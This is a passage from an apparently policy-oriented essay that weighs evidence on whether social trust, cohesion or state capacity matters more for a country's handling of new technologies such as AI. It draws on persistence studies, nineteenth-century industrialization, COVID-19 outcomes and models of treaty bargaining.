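Algan and Cahuc estimate that with Sweden's level of inherited trust, income per head in 2000 would have been 6 percent higher in the United Kingdom, 7 percent in Germany, 11 percent in France, 17 percent in Italy and 69 percent in Russia. Their estimate for Africa, which they treat as one country, is 546 percent.

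The African figure is a reason to doubt the method. Most Americans with African ancestry descend from people whom slave traders brought to the United States by force, and if they trust strangers less, their treatment in the country is an obvious explanation. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about trust in Ghana or Kenya. A milder form of this problem affects every group, because people choose which ancestors to mention. *Migration and the epidemiological approach* (Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues, 2024) examines this self-selection into foreign ancestries.

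The estimates for 1935 also come from very few respondents. Müller, Uslaner and Torgler (2012), in a comment also titled *Inherited Trust and Growth*, called most of the samples tiny. Algan and Cahuc included groups with as few as about 15 respondents. If 40 percent of such a group trusts others, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points either way, whereas the estimated gap between French and Swedish Americans for 1935 was 4 points. The estimates of trust inherited in 1935 were unrelated to trust in the home countries today. Algan and Cahuc attribute this to changes in trust over the century, but a measure that was mostly noise would also show no relationship.

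Noise in a measure more often hides a real effect than creates a false one, so this criticism alone would not invalidate the study. *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"* (Eder, 2018) is more damaging because it showed that the original estimates measured inherited trust and initial income with different time lags, which could bias the result. The original robustness checks might have removed the bias, but they had data problems and lacked a constant term. Once Eder corrected these errors, the main finding no longer held. The method is still clever, but the study's percentages are not reliable estimates of the economic harm from distrust.

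### The slave trade and the problem of maps

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon asked whether distrust from the slave trades across the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean has lasted. As insecurity spread during the trades, Africans kidnapped and sold neighbours and even relatives, so a habit of suspicion would have been sensible. Nunn and Wantchekon matched a 2005 survey of Africans with estimates of how many people traders had taken from each ethnic group between 1400 and 1900. Members of the groups that lost more people were less trusting, even of their relatives and neighbours.

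The causation might run the other way, since groups that already distrusted one another may have sold more captives. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used an instrument, a variable that affected exposure to the slave trade but should not affect trust today in any other way. They chose the distance from the coast to where a respondent's ancestors lived, and controlled for how far from the coast the respondent lives now. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in neighbours was 0.16 points lower for each additional unit of their logarithmic measure of slave exports, and 0.25 points lower when they used the instrument.

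Distance from the coast fails as an instrument if it affected trust other than through the slave trade, and missionaries, merchants and colonial officials also arrived by the coast. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore checked Asian countries that had no comparable slave trade, and did not find the same link between distance from the coast and trust. They also looked at Africans who had moved away from their ancestors' homelands. Most of the effect moved with them, which suggests that it comes mainly from norms passed down in families rather than from bad local government.

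Studies like this one, which link events centuries ago to attitudes or incomes today, are known as persistence studies. In 2019 the economic historian Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind many of them. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, crops, religion and much else, so if a researcher treats them as independent, a meaningless match between two maps can look like overwhelming evidence. Suppose that data from 400 villages yield an estimate four times its standard error, which would normally count as very strong evidence. If the villages really form 25 clusters of 16 nearly identical villages, there are only 25 independent observations. The correct standard error is then √(400/25) = 4 times as large, which makes it as large as the estimate itself, so the data no longer give good evidence of an effect.

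In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with spatial noise, random numbers that vary smoothly across a map as real geography does. In most cases the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable had. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often appeared to explain the noise too.

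Defenders of the field can answer that the criticism applies mainly to simple correlations between maps. Nunn and Wantchekon reported standard errors that allowed for similarity between nearby places, and their comparison of people who had moved away depends less on geography. Smooth noise also doesn't explain why the coast matters in Africa but not in Asia. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) discusses spatial correlation and proposes a stricter standard that combines robust correlations, natural experiments and studies of immigrants' children. It finds moderate evidence that causes can act through parents over such long periods. That seems about right for the slave trade study, which has more independent checks than most. However, its export figures for ethnic groups are estimates that Nunn and Wantchekon made by dividing up country totals.

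The trust studies are also hard to reconcile. If distrust can survive for a century or more after the slave trade ended, no government will restore trust in time to deal with AI. Yet Algan and Cahuc's argument requires trust to have changed a great deal between 1935 and 2000, and children seem to have acquired a new national identity at school under Ujamaa.

### A randomized test of state capacity

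Researchers can randomize state capacity more easily than cohesion, because a government can introduce a new system in some districts before others. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric smartcards this way to pay pensions and public-works wages. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people received the cards (*Building State Capacity*, 2016). Before the cards, officials could pocket money by inventing workers or underpaying real ones.

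Payments became faster and more predictable in the subdistricts that adopted the new system first, and the share of public-works money that went missing fell by about 40 percent, even though the system handled only about half of the payments after two years. These subdistricts were chosen at random, so differences in wealth, diversity or trust are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The experiment is strong evidence that a state can become more capable at one well-defined task within a couple of years, without first becoming more united. It is not evidence about harder tasks, such as inspecting advanced AI, because everybody agrees on what a correct payment is, while AI inspectors would have to decide what counts as dangerous. Andhra Pradesh's government also wanted the cards to work, and the experiment could not test what would happen without that support.

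### When technology causes the division

Technology changed the state in Andhra Pradesh, and it can also change politics. Hand-workers broke machines in the nineteenth century, and workers in a similar position today can respond by voting. A country's divisions may therefore result from the technology it seems to be handling badly.

The best recent evidence comes from studies of industrial robots. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone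 to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election.

Even a small effect could have changed the outcome, because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point. Fewer than one voter in 200 had to switch sides to reverse the result. The estimate is vulnerable to Kelly's objection, because robots cluster in the car-making regions around the Great Lakes, where voters shared other reasons for anger.

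Comparing individuals removes some of this difficulty. In a 2021 article on robots and the radical right, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's present job is a misleading guide to exposure, since a worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a van. They therefore measured exposure using the job each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots arrived, how automatable that job was, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support radical-right parties, and views on immigration or tradition did not account for the link.

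Computers had a different effect in Britain. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed workers there from 1997 to 2017 in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022). Digital investment in an industry benefited its workers with medium or high education, who then became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the party in office. A technology that benefits many people modestly may therefore calm politics. Whether AI has the same effect will depend on who gains from it, and it affects the educated office workers who benefited from computers.

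These results weaken any argument that division causes bad policy but does not also result from it. A country that automates quickly and compensates nobody may become polarized, and then find it harder to pass laws about the next wave of automation.

### From villages to nations

Most of the studies that more credibly isolate the effects of division concern schools, drains and security in poor countries, and their results may not hold at a larger scale. In household surveys of more than 6,000 rural communities in 20 African countries, the share of women who can read is, other things equal, three to five percentage points higher in the most diverse communities than in homogeneous ones, but ten to twelve points lower in the most diverse provinces than in homogeneous ones.

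A national fractionalization index does not measure where groups live within a country. A country split evenly between two groups scores 0.5 whether every village is evenly mixed or every village belongs wholly to one group. People in the mixed villages deal with the other group every day, while people in the separated villages may know it only as a rival for the national budget.

The effects of diversity may also differ with income. In Alesina and La Ferrara's model, having more groups raises output because people with different skills complement one another, but it reduces enjoyment of shared public services because groups want different things or dislike sharing. Economies with many specialized jobs benefit more from varied skills. In their data on countries and American localities, more diverse places grew more slowly, but the difference was smaller among richer places. Richer places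 may also have better institutions for settling disputes, so the pattern does not establish that skills are the reason.

The mechanism in Kampala is especially hard to apply to AI policy in a large country. Neighbours fail to clean a drain partly because nobody can tell who shirked or find that person afterwards. Members of Congress vote in public and are easy to find. They care a great deal about their reputations, but mainly among their own party's voters, who may punish them for cooperating with the other side.

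## Historical case comparisons from industrialization to computing

Comparing whole countries avoids the problem of generalizing from villages to nations. But the comparisons are difficult because few countries have led a technological revolution or badly missed one, and historians already know the outcomes when they compare them.

### RAND's seven traits

*The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022) summarizes a 15-month RAND study, commissioned by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, of what makes nations succeed in long rivalries. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Michael Mazarr on American decline and possible revival* (2022), Mazarr said his team first listed the causes of national success that earlier historians and economists had proposed. They looked for these causes in 12 historical cases, from ancient Rome to the present United States, dropping, merging or splitting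 them along the way. Then they searched for modern statistical research on the remaining causes. He calls the final list "somewhat subjective". The team did not score countries because the historical data were too poor.

The list has seven traits: national ambition, a unified identity, opportunity for people from every group, a state that actively promotes success, effective institutions, a readiness to learn and adapt, and diversity combined with pluralism. Mazarr cites the United Kingdom, Meiji Japan and the United States as countries that gained from a unified identity, and the Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union as examples of the risks of a fractured one.

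Unity and diversity can coexist, since people can be loyal to a country while disagreeing with most of its other citizens. But pluralism in Mazarr's study also means overlapping sources of authority, and each additional authority can refuse to cooperate. Mazarr answers that every trait does harm in excess, and that too much unity can become an orthodoxy that stifles new ideas. This is sensible, but he does not say how much unity is enough, and he writes that the necessary degree varied from case to case. His theory can therefore explain any decline as the result of either too much unity or too little.

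The study also relies heavily on successful countries. Mazarr reports that his team found no nation that became globally predominant and stayed so for long without some form of national ambition. Suppose 10 of 100 countries became great powers and all 10 were ambitious. If only 9 of the other 90 were ambitious, an ambitious country had a 10 in 19 chance of success, and ambition looks very important. If 81 of the other 90 were ambitious, the chance was 10 in 91, hardly better than the 10 in 100 for countries in general. The winners look the same in both cases, so studying them alone can't show which is true. The three failed empires help a little, but all three had been great powers first, so they are better evidence about decline than about why most countries never rise.

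Hindsight is also a problem, because the traits came from books that set out to explain why the winners won, and the researchers knew each outcome when they judged whether a society had been united. Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) stress in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* that dominant powers had the traits that suited their era. That is more plausible than the same traits working throughout history, but nobody can be sure which traits suited an era until it is over. Mazarr presents the study as the start of a debate, and he told the Niskanen Center that he would accept historical evidence for removing a trait from the list.

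He rates national unity among the four traits most at risk in the United States, because fragmentation and polarization are growing. He does not put the active state or effective institutions in that group. The study did not compare the United States with its rivals, so it can't show whether American division is worse than China's.

A fairer test would judge countries using only what people could have known before the outcome. China and Japan in the mid-nineteenth century allow a rough version of this test.

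### China and Japan after 1850

By 1895 Japan had a central government, compulsory schooling and a growing railway network, and had defeated China in a war. Yet in 1850 an observer who valued unity and a strong state would probably have expected China to do better. China's emperor governed 14 million square kilometres through a central bureaucracy that recruited officials by examination. Japan's military ruler, the shogun, directly controlled only 15 percent of the country. Some 260 lords held most of the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws, and Japan had no national treasury or army.

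Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, explain this reversal by the sizes of China and Japan and the directions from which threats came. Before the 1840s China's main danger was invasion from the northern steppe, so it made sense to concentrate power in the north. British warships then threatened the coast while Russia pressed on the land frontier. Japan had faced no serious threat until American ships arrived in 1853.

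In the model, each country is a line, 18 units long for China and 2 for Japan. Each unit yields 10 in tax. A government builds capacity at one base, and that capacity falls by 8 for every unit of distance from the base. Capacity of M costs 10 + 0.1M², so one very strong base costs far more than two moderate ones. A government that leaves too long a stretch undefended falls to a revolution.

Against a steppe threat of strength 20, China needs a capacity of only 18.4 near the northern frontier. This costs 44 and leaves 136 of the 180 it collects. If a threat of strength 5 then appears at the other end, a single base has to reach both frontiers, and the capacity it needs is

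M = (20 + 5)/2 + (8 × 18)/2 − 4.8 = 79.7.

The first term is the average of the two threats, and the second is the capacity lost over half the length of the country. The last term allows for the short stretches that a government can safely leave undefended. The table compares one government with two, using the same numbers for China and a threat of 5 at each end of Japan.

| Country | Governments | Tax collected | Cost of capacity | Left over |
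|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | One | 180 | 645 | −465 |
| China | Two | 90 each | 44 and 11 | 46 and 79 |
| Japan | Two | 10 each | 11 each | −1 each |
| Japan | One | 20 | 17 | 3 |

New threats therefore push a large country towards splitting up and a small one towards uniting. A very small country cannot afford to defend itself whether united or divided, which is how Koyama and colleagues explain why Korea and Vietnam lost their independence. They chose the numbers in their example for clarity, so the arithmetic shows that the argument is consistent but does not measure the size of the effect.

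Their history weakens the cohesion thesis more than their model does, because ordinary people in both China and Japan fought reform. Popular hostility helped end China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line that was gone by 1877. In Japan, peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874 against conscription, schooling and a new land tax. Some believed the government was draining people's blood and sending it to foreigners along the telegraph lines. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the uprisings. The government executed many of the leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three. In 1877 it put down a rebellion by 80,000 samurai.

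Japan's leaders took power through a civil war in 1868. They quarrelled about the speed and method of reform but agreed that the country had to change. China's leaders disagreed about whether to reform at all, and conservative officials called the reformers traitors. Agreement among leaders may therefore matter more than trust among the public. A review of Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, a book on Japan's development, points out that Chinese officials such as Li Hongzhang also wanted to develop their country, so a desire for progress does not by itself explain the difference between the two countries.

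China's government was also weaker than its central organization suggested. Sng and Moriguchi argue in *Asia's Little Divergence* that a ruler cannot watch distant officials closely, so he has to keep taxes low and government small to stop them from exploiting the public. The government could issue orders to every province but had few people in the countryside to carry them out.

Internal division may still have done much to weaken China's central government. The provinces first gained their own armies and taxes in the 1850s to fight the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed millions, so foreign threats were not the only reason for decentralization. The ruling dynasty was Manchu, most of its subjects were Han Chinese, and the court kept its provincial officials weak for fear of losing control. When it finally allowed provincial assemblies, they helped to overthrow it in 1911–12. Koyama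 and colleagues do not claim that size and geography explain every case. But the comparison does rule out the idea that a foreign threat is enough to produce reform. Taylor's theory of creative insecurity needs an explanation for why the same Western powers pushed Japan into reform decades before China.

### Machine-breaking and reform in Britain

Britain industrialized first, and between 1811 and 1816 textile workers known as Luddites smashed knitting frames and other equipment in the Midlands and the North. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

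A larger wave of violence began in 1830, when farm labourers rioted in the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities in 45 counties. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold.

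To find out where farmers used threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements and added reports from agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1 percent where they found a machine and 13.6 percent elsewhere. But farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. To address this, they used soil type, which riots do not change, to predict where farmers would adopt the machines. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers were less likely to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had been no more violent before 1830.

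Caprettini and Voth provide good evidence that machines caused riots, but not of how many they caused. In a simple comparison, each machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots. When they use only the differences in machine numbers that soil predicts, the estimate rises to between 6.4 and 6.6. They think the lower estimate is too low partly because newspapers missed most machines. The higher estimate cannot be literally right, because at 6.4 riots each, the roughly 600 machines in the data would account for 3,840 riots, and those parishes had only about 3,000 altogether.

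In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, where labourers could find other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, on which labourers used to keep animals. These are simple correlations, but they suggest that the violence depended a good deal on whether labourers had another way to support themselves.

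The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and technology adoption slowed for decades in the areas where the riots took place. This finding is only weak evidence that unrest holds technology back, because the published article's abstract omits it.

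Reform came slowly. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, and Caprettini and Voth cite research that connects the riots to this change. Parliament also limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, abolished most tariffs on imported grain in 1846 and gave trade unions legal status in 1871. But it made poor relief harsher in 1834, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884, more than half a century after the riots.

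Britain's record, though mixed, is unusually good. *America's decline looms, a renewal is doubtful*, an opinion column in Deccan Herald, reports that RAND researchers looked for great powers that had recovered from decline and found such recoveries "difficult to detect in the historical record". The column treats Victorian Britain as the most encouraging precedent for the United States. Britain's example is less encouraging for workers who lose their jobs to machines. A capable state used force to keep the machines running, and most of the labourers who lost their winter wages in 1830 died before they could vote.

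### The American counterexample

Mazarr lists the United States among the countries that benefited from a strong national identity, but it fought a civil war in the middle of its industrialization, and more than 600,000 soldiers died. If the South had won, the country would probably now be a standard example of fractured identity. Class conflict also turned violent in the railway strike of 1877, when strikers fought militia and federal troops in several cities and about 100 people were killed. Even so, the United States was the world's largest manufacturer by the end of the century.

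The split even made some decisions easier. In 1859 President James Buchanan vetoed a bill to fund colleges of agriculture and engineering with federal land. Congress passed a similar bill in 1862, along with one for a railway to the Pacific, after the southern states had seceded and most of their members had left. In Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition, a dispute ends when one side gives in, but these disputes ended because the remaining members no longer needed the South's consent.

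Defenders of the cohesion thesis can reasonably reply that most industry was in the North, which was more united than the country as a whole, and that the North's victory preserved a single national market. The South stayed poorer for generations. Plentiful land, coal and immigrants may also have outweighed the harm from division, and no neighbour was strong enough to exploit that division. The American case therefore shows that a country can adopt new technology very successfully without being united, but not how much better a more united country would have done.

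### Skills instead of unity

National unity plays almost no part in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation of economic power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most are those that best spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which many industries can use. This requires a large number of ordinary engineers and technicians more than a few brilliant inventors. He contrasts this with the usual view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

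*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews, describes Ding's evidence. In Britain, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped factories mechanize quickly. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools through its factories and basic chemical processes through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely in the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding also tests the link between software engineering skills and computer use in a larger set of countries.

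Japan is his most useful case, because on the usual view it should have overtaken the United States, and it didn't. It also fits the cohesion thesis poorly. Japan was much more ethnically homogeneous than the United States and had a famously capable civil service, yet it got less out of computers. Another of the reviewers, David Kang, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up. Its population was about half as large, so it would have needed twice the output per head to match total American output. But population doesn't explain why computers spread less widely through Japanese firms.

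Ding's theory has some of the same weaknesses as the RAND study. Drezner objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, so the theory is of little use for prediction. Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions produce the right skills before looking at which countries succeeded. Drezner also calls the argument "devoid of politics" because it barely covers who loses when a technology spreads. The theory therefore offers no guidance on how a government should handle a problem like Britain's threshing machines.

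Ding's claim is narrower than some readers suppose. In a 2025 podcast from the Brussels research institute ECIPE, he said that his book does not try to fully explain why Britain became a great power. He examines how new technology made Britain more productive, assuming that technology drove its rise. Skills could therefore be the immediate cause of success, while cohesion or a capable state was a cause of the skills.

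There is good reason to think that state capacity helps build a country's skills. The American land-grant colleges of 1862 depended on federal land and on a Congress able to pass the law. Japan's government imposed schooling even as peasants burned schools to stop it. Mazarr points to American government support for scholarships, education and research, including the military programme that led to the internet. Britain is the main exception, because its engineers learned largely through apprenticeships and private associations. A comparison that held skills constant would therefore understate what capable states contribute, at least outside Britain.

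The evidence that cohesion builds skills is weaker. Diverse communities in Busia, Kenya, raised less money for schools, but the link between diversity and schooling across countries disappeared once Millrine and Vujić controlled for region and colonial history. The United States also built its engineering colleges during its worst period of division.

AI may also change how much skills matter. Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it has more of the software engineers this requires across its economy. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might instead drive its own spread by replacing workers. If AI systems can do much of the engineering needed to install other AI systems, a shortage of engineers will hold a country back less than it did with steam engines or computers.

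### What the cases cover

Most of this history is about how quickly countries adopted new technology. This is true of Ding's transitions, the railways of China and Japan, and American industrialization. Skills and capable government seem to have mattered more for the speed of adoption than unity did, since Britain, Japan and the United States all adopted new technology quickly despite serious violence at home.

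The riots in Britain and Japan concern social adjustment. The Japanese government lowered the land tax within four years of the first revolts, while British labourers waited much longer for most of the concessions they got. Two countries are too few to explain the difference. Japan's leaders had an urgent reason to prevent further peasant unrest because they had just fought a civil war and feared colonization.

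Japan also offers limited evidence on international agreements. In the 1850s Western powers imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts and fixed Japan's tariffs. After building a modern legal system and army, Japan negotiated an end to the exemption in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan got better terms as its state became more capable, though these agreements dealt with trade and sovereignty rather than restraint in using a technology.

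None of these comparisons was designed to study how countries control a technology's dangers. Steamboats are one of the few nineteenth-century examples of such control. Their boilers often exploded on American rivers, and Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838. In 1852 it passed a much stronger one, which set up a federal inspection service to test boilers and license engineers. The country was divided over slavery and nine years from civil war, so division did not make regulation impossible. But it took Congress decades of explosions to act, even though the danger was easy to see and the victims included wealthy passengers.

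## Evidence from pandemics and arms control

Pandemics and nuclear weapons are much better documented than steamboat boilers. Every country faced COVID-19 at about the same time, so researchers can compare how well each one contained it. Nuclear weapons are the main case in which rival powers have agreed to limit a technology that could destroy them.

### Trust and preparedness in the pandemic

The Global Health Security Index rates countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Shortly before COVID-19, it ranked the United States first among 195 countries. The United States then had one of the world's highest death rates from the disease.

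Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, examined whether such scores had predicted how well other countries fared. They studied 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and used two outcomes: infections per person, and the share of infected people who died. Most countries missed most of their cases, so the infection figures are estimates based on reported cases, hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys.

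They first adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, national income and probable past exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality figures for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and other health risks. Then they compared the results with 28 indicators, one at a time. With 28 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about three in four, so they set the threshold at 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

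None of the preparedness scores passed this test for either outcome, and neither did government effectiveness, state fragility, democracy or populism. Infections were lower in countries with more trust in government, more trust between people and less corruption. If these links are causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by 12.9 percent. Doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by 40.3 percent (range 24 to 51 percent). Trust made no clear difference to the share of infected people who died, which is plausible because survival depends mostly on age and health.

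The 40 percent figure is easy to overrate. Low trust in other people was closely correlated with inequality and corruption, and testing one indicator at a time cannot separate their effects. Trust surveys also cover far fewer than 177 countries, so a few extreme cases can strongly influence the result. China is one, with a very high trust score and an estimated 1 infection per 1,000 people, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. It is also unclear how trust might have reduced infections. Bollyky and colleagues found that trusting countries vaccinated more people, but the link between trust and infections had already appeared by October 2020, before vaccines were available. They report that reductions in people's movements were linked only to low corruption.

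Other studies of trust disagree. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found that in 35 mostly rich countries up to November 2020, each extra percentage point of trust in government was associated with about 7.5 fewer deaths per million people, but trust mattered less as the pandemic went on. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better. He also describes a study of 107 countries in which trust in other people was associated with more deaths, perhaps because people took fewer precautions with those they trusted. In Germany, according to *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, states with more trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in the first year but larger increases later. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* suggests that people who trust the government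 may leave too much of the work to it.

### The argument over preparedness scores

The finding that preparedness made no difference is also disputed. A well-prepared country detects more of its cases, so it can look worse than a country that hardly tests anyone. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that rich countries recorded 28 percent of their infections and sub-Saharan Africa less than half of 1 percent. After correcting for this, it found that a 10 percent higher score on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index was associated with 13.5 percent fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9.1 percent fewer in the first 300. An earlier study of excess deaths, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023),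 also supported the index, according to a summary on the GHS Index website. Both studies had co-authors from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

Under-reporting cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also used corrected infection estimates from the same institute. The two teams adjusted for different factors and looked at different periods. For example, Ledesma and colleagues controlled for income but not for altitude or population density. An effect that depends on such choices is probably modest.

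Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, offer a reasonable explanation. Among 59 countries with complete monthly death records, those with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when the researchers compared rich countries only with each other and emerging economies only with each other, so the scores seem to have measured general development as much as preparation for a pandemic. Two of the index's six parts, early detection and "risk environment", were clearly linked to deaths in 2021. Risk environment includes government effectiveness, social inclusion and public trust in health advice, so part of the index's success may come from the same social conditions its critics emphasize.

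Geography also affected how useful preparation was. A briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher preparedness scores strongly predicted lower excess deaths in non-island places, but had no meaningful link with excess deaths on islands. An island can close its borders much more easily than a country like Germany.

### Partisan gaps in the United States

American states shared a federal government and had access to the same vaccines, but their COVID-19 death rates varied widely. After adjustment for age and illness, the rate was 147 deaths per 100,000 people in Hawaii and 581 in Arizona. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) found lower death rates in states where more people trusted one another and higher rates in states where more people had voted Republican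 in 2020. Death rates were not linked to the governor's party, public health spending or the number of public health staff, but they were lower where more people had access to good medical care.

Party affiliation affected behaviour from early in the pandemic. *The health costs of losing political representation* cites a study of 15 million smartphones in which people in Republican counties kept less distance from others, and another in which party affiliation was the best predictor of who wore a mask.

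Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, examined individuals instead of states. They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter records from 2017. Before all adults were eligible for a vaccine, excess death rates were about the same for both parties' voters. Afterwards, deaths were about 26 percent above normal among Republicans and 18 percent among Democrats. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

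The timing is good evidence that vaccination was part of the reason for the gap, but Wallace and his co-authors did not know who had been vaccinated. Almost all of the gap came from Ohio, and Florida had no significant gap over the pandemic as a whole. National loyalties alone would not produce such a difference between the states. The result also conflicts with another study. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found death rates up to three times higher in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules between October 2020 and February 2021, mostly before people could get vaccinated. Counties differ in many ways besides party, so Wallace's data on individuals are more convincing, but they cover only two states.

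Some of the partisan gap may have little to do with COVID-19. Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, followed Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 percent of those who called themselves very liberal died of disease, and the rate among the very conservative was 1.14 percentage points higher. Most of that gap remained when Elder and O'Brian excluded COVID-19 deaths. In a separate survey, people on the right trusted their own doctors less. These findings are descriptive and based on few deaths, but they suggest that distrust may affect health beyond any one emergency.

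The United States helped develop effective vaccines and had early supplies, but it ranked 66th in the share of residents who completed the first course. Its laboratories, money and capable companies were enough to produce the vaccine but not to get people to take it. Formal capacity still helped, since states that imposed protective rules had fewer infections. It seems least effective where success depends on millions of people each deciding to cooperate, which is also where the evidence that trust matters is strongest.

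### Bargaining abroad and at home

Agreements between countries need the cooperation of far fewer people, but some of those people can veto a deal. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and also has to get the result approved at home. Putnam calls the set of deals a country would approve its "win-set". An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

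Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections of missile bases to allow each year. The foreign country will accept at most 70. The home country wants more, and approval there takes 67 of 100 senators. The president's party has 55 senators, who will accept any number from 40 up. The other 45 senators each have a different minimum, from 41 to 85. The president needs 12 of them, and the twelfth insists on at least 52. Any number from 52 to 70 would therefore be acceptable to both the Senate and the foreign country, and if the countries split the difference, they agree on 61.

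| Opposition senators' minimums | Twelfth senator's minimum | Possible deals | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 to 85 | 52 | 52 to 70 | 61 |
| Each 15 higher | 67 | 67 to 70 | 68.5 |
| Each 20 higher | 72 | None | None |

Up to a point, a tougher opposition helps the president, who can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below 67. The foreign country then concedes more. If the opposition becomes slightly tougher, no agreement is possible. The approval rule matters as much as the division. If a simple majority were enough, the president's party could approve any number from 40 to 70, whatever the opposition wanted.

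The example assumes that every senator cares about inspections. If a senator mainly wants the president to fail, no foreign concession can win that senator's vote. Such partisan hostility makes agreement harder without giving the president any bargaining advantage.

Putnam also distinguishes between voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it benefits, and involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise approved at home. Foreign governments may struggle to tell the two apart, since a leader who never meant to keep a promise can blame the legislature.

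### Polarization and the reliability of promises

Even after a country approves a treaty, its next government may withdraw. In *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), Kenneth Schultz argues that polarization makes it harder to win support from both parties for treaties and military action, and to agree on the lessons of past failures. He argues that it also makes policy swing more between administrations and gives foreign powers more opportunities to interfere in American politics. Schultz relies on history rather than statistical tests, but his point about policy swings is intuitive.

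Suppose a foreign government must give up something worth 30 to join a pact and gains 10 for every year that the United States complies. The pact will last six years unless the opposition wins an American election two years from now and withdraws. If the opposition has a 50 percent chance of winning, the pact is worth 20 for the first two years plus 0.5 × 40 for the last four, or 40 in total, and the foreign government joins. If the chance is 80 percent, the pact is worth only 28, and the government refuses. An election doesn't reduce the pact's value if both parties would keep it, so the parties' disagreement about the pact itself matters more than how much their supporters dislike each other.

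The nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known example. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke any deal that Congress had not approved. President Trump withdrew in 2018. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, both times after the presidency changed parties.

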